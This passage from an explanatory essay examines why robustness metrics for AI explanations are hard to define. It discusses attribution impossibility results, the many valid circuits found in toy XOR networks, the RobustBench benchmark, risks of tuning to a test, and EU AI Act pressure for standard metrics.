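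A robustness formula that always rewards smoothness will therefore penalise every useful explanation of this model near b = 0. But the theorem applies only to some models. Explanations of linear models, for example, can have both properties. Fokkema and colleagues also suggest returning a set of attributions instead of one. The proof assumes a continuous line of valid inputs, which exists for brightness but not between two sentences. The conflict of purposes still arises with text, because two reviews that differ by one word may require opposite advice.

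In *The Attribution Impossibility*, Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026) use "stable" differently, to mean agreement between copies of a model trained from different random seeds. If "sometimes" and "tedious" always appear together in the training data, one copy may rely mostly on the first word and another on the second. A ranking that stays the same across copies is then wrong about one of them, unless it ranks the two words equally. The researchers found unstable rankings in 68 percent of 77 public datasets, and report that averaging over at least 25 models reduces reversals to below 1 percent. Their theorem does not limit how one fixed model's explanation responds when the text is edited.

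### Many circuits that pass the same test

Even in principle, the tests for circuits may not single out one answer. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained networks small enough for a program to list all their circuits. One network had two hidden layers of three neurons each and computed XOR, which is true when exactly one of its two inputs is true.

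The researchers found 85 circuits in this network that each reproduced its answers perfectly on its own. They then interpreted the neurons in each circuit as logic gates such as AND and OR, and found an average of about 536 interpretations per circuit that were consistent with its activations. They also started from two candidate algorithms for XOR and searched for groups of neurons that responded to interventions exactly as each algorithm predicted. They found matches for both algorithms, 159 in total.

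As the networks' hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit readings rose from 38 to 910,000. Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced the number, but only up to four gates. The researchers also found 3,209 valid circuits in the last layers of a network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones.

These counterexamples come from toy networks. Méloux and colleagues acknowledge that large language models may behave differently, but they think anyone who expects the problem to disappear should show why. They also leave open whether the problem matters, since someone who only wants to predict or control a model may be content with any circuit that works.

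How this affects robustness depends on which kind of robustness a study measures. The distance between the circuits found for a sentence and for its paraphrase is hard to interpret, because the search may have picked two of the many circuits that were valid for both. A study that tests a fixed circuit on new inputs avoids this problem, since it can score each of the 85 circuits separately. New inputs may also rule out some circuits, because circuits that behave the same on one set of sentences can behave differently on another. This is unlikely to help with XOR, which has only four possible inputs apart from noise.

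These results rule out some kinds of universal score, but it may still be possible to define robustness once researchers fix the purpose, the inputs and the test. The results don't settle whether researchers could agree on those choices.

### How image researchers agreed on a test

Research on image classifiers suggests that they could. By 2020 there were thousands of papers on adversarial examples, and it was often unclear which of the proposed defences worked, because weak attacks made models look robust. Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2020), in *RobustBench*, responded with a public leaderboard. Its main measure is robust accuracy:

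$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\mathbf 1\big[f(x_i+\delta)=y_i\ \text{for every}\ \delta\ \text{with}\ \|\delta\|_\infty\le\varepsilon\big]$$

This is the share of n images that the classifier f labels correctly under every permitted change. Here $y_i$ is the correct label, and δ is now a change to the pixels. For CIFAR-10, a collection of small images in ten classes, ε is 8/255. Nobody can check every permitted change, so the leaderboard uses AutoAttack, a set of four attacks with no settings to adjust. The result is an upper limit on the true robust accuracy.

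Fixing these choices made scores from different years comparable. The best model in an early version of the leaderboard had a robust accuracy of about 67 percent on CIFAR-10. By 2024 the record was 71 percent, and *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues, 2024) raised it to 74 percent.

The agreed test does not measure robustness especially accurately. Its radius is supposed to be small enough that an attacked image keeps its correct label, but Bartoldson and colleagues estimate from a small human study that about 10 percent of the attacked images no longer fit their labels. A classifier could therefore approach 100 percent accuracy on the test only by giving some images labels that people would reject.

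Others object to the strength of the attack. *Is RobustBench/AutoAttack a suitable Benchmark for Adversarial Robustness?* (2021) calls the default setting unrealistically strong, since even simple programs can detect the altered images. *Beyond Accuracy* (2025), a comparison of image classifiers, used milder attacks for its main results. AutoAttack had pushed nearly all models without special training below 10 percent accuracy, which left little to compare. The paper still reported AutoAttack results alongside its own, so AutoAttack serves roughly as a working convention, even among researchers who dislike it.

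### What the same step would require for text

A leaderboard for explanations would have to cover one kind of explanation at a time. The table compares the choices behind RobustBench with possible counterparts for word scores.

| Choice | RobustBench | Possible counterpart for word scores |
|---|---|---|
| Permitted changes | Up to 8/255 per pixel | A published list of replacements that people have checked in context |
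| Failure | A wrong label | A large change in the ranking while the model's output stays nearly the same |
| Search | Four fixed attacks | Fixed attacks on the explainer, with a fixed number of attempts |
| Entries not allowed | Random classifiers, classifiers without usable gradients, and those that solve an optimisation problem for each input | To be decided |

The permitted changes to the input are the easiest part of a general definition to settle. People would have to do a lot of checking, and some changes would still alter the input's meaning, but the image benchmark remained useful despite a similar flaw.

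Failure is harder to define. A permitted change to an image leaves its correct label the same, so any other label is a mistake. But some permitted edits to a language model's input may warrant a new explanation, and the condition in the table would count that new explanation as a failure. Researchers could accept this error to keep results comparable. But if a tenth of the permitted edits warranted a new explanation, an explainer could get a perfect score only by being wrong about that tenth.

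The last row could be the hardest to apply to explainers. Croce and colleagues excluded certain classifiers because standard attacks fail on them even though they are not robust, and similar rules would exclude some of the most common explainers. LIME samples at random and fits a small model to each input, so it would break two of the rules. The yes-or-no lists of active features from sparse autoencoders have no useful gradients, although an attack can use the underlying scores instead. Leaving such methods out would make a benchmark more reliable, but it would not answer the question many users have, and testing them would require slower attacks designed for each method.

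### The cost of tuning to the test

Once a score matters, developers will optimise for it. Croce and colleagues worried that new defences would adapt to AutoAttack, their benchmark's standard test, so they invited outside researchers to attack the listed models with methods designed for each one. The danger is greater for explanations because an explainer can become more stable by becoming less accurate, whereas a classifier tuned to the benchmark must still give correct labels.

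In the earlier example, "tedious" scored 0.42 and "sometimes" scored 0.40. Replacing "tedious" with "dull" changed the top word, because "dull" scored 0.40 and "sometimes" rose to 0.43. A developer could hide this change by adding 0.05 to a word's score for each position it stands before the last word. "Sometimes" comes one position before "tedious", so it would gain 0.05 more than "tedious" does and rank first both before and after the edit. The explainer would then pass the test, but only because it ranks the wrong word first for the original text.

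Adding a faithfulness test to the stability test would detect a large bonus, but perhaps not one just big enough to decide close cases. Developers could also tune to the faithfulness test, particularly if it removes words in the same way as their explainer. Private test data and a changing set of attacks would make tuning harder, but they would also make this year's scores less comparable with last year's, and the test was kept fixed to allow that comparison.

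### Pressure from regulation

Regulators may want an agreed measure before researchers are ready to offer one. In *Bridging the Gap in XAI*, Seth and Sankarapu (2025) base their case for standard metrics partly on Article 13 of the European Union's AI Act, which requires high-risk AI systems to be transparent. They argue that companies will struggle to demonstrate compliance without such metrics, and that auditors currently cannot reject a poor explanation. They also warn that a company could choose evaluation settings that favour its own method, which is easier when no settings are standard.

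Seth and Sankarapu call for metrics but do not supply a formula. They also report the opposing view that universal metrics are unrealistic because a hospital and a financial auditor need different things from an explanation. As a compromise, they favour core benchmarks for widely accepted properties such as fidelity and robustness, with additional metrics for each industry. Someone would still have to choose the edits, distances and thresholds for the core benchmarks, and a hospital and an auditor might disagree about those too.

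Caraker and colleagues read the same article as requiring less. They argue that unstable attributions are among the "known and foreseeable circumstances" that companies must disclose under Article 13(3)(b)(ii), which covers circumstances that may affect a system's expected accuracy, robustness or cybersecurity. This is an interpretation by three independent researchers, not a legal ruling. If it is right, a company could meet that duty by stating the conditions under which its explanations are known to fail, such as certain edits or unfamiliar kinds of text. The company would need tests to find those conditions, but it would not have to use the same formula as every other company.
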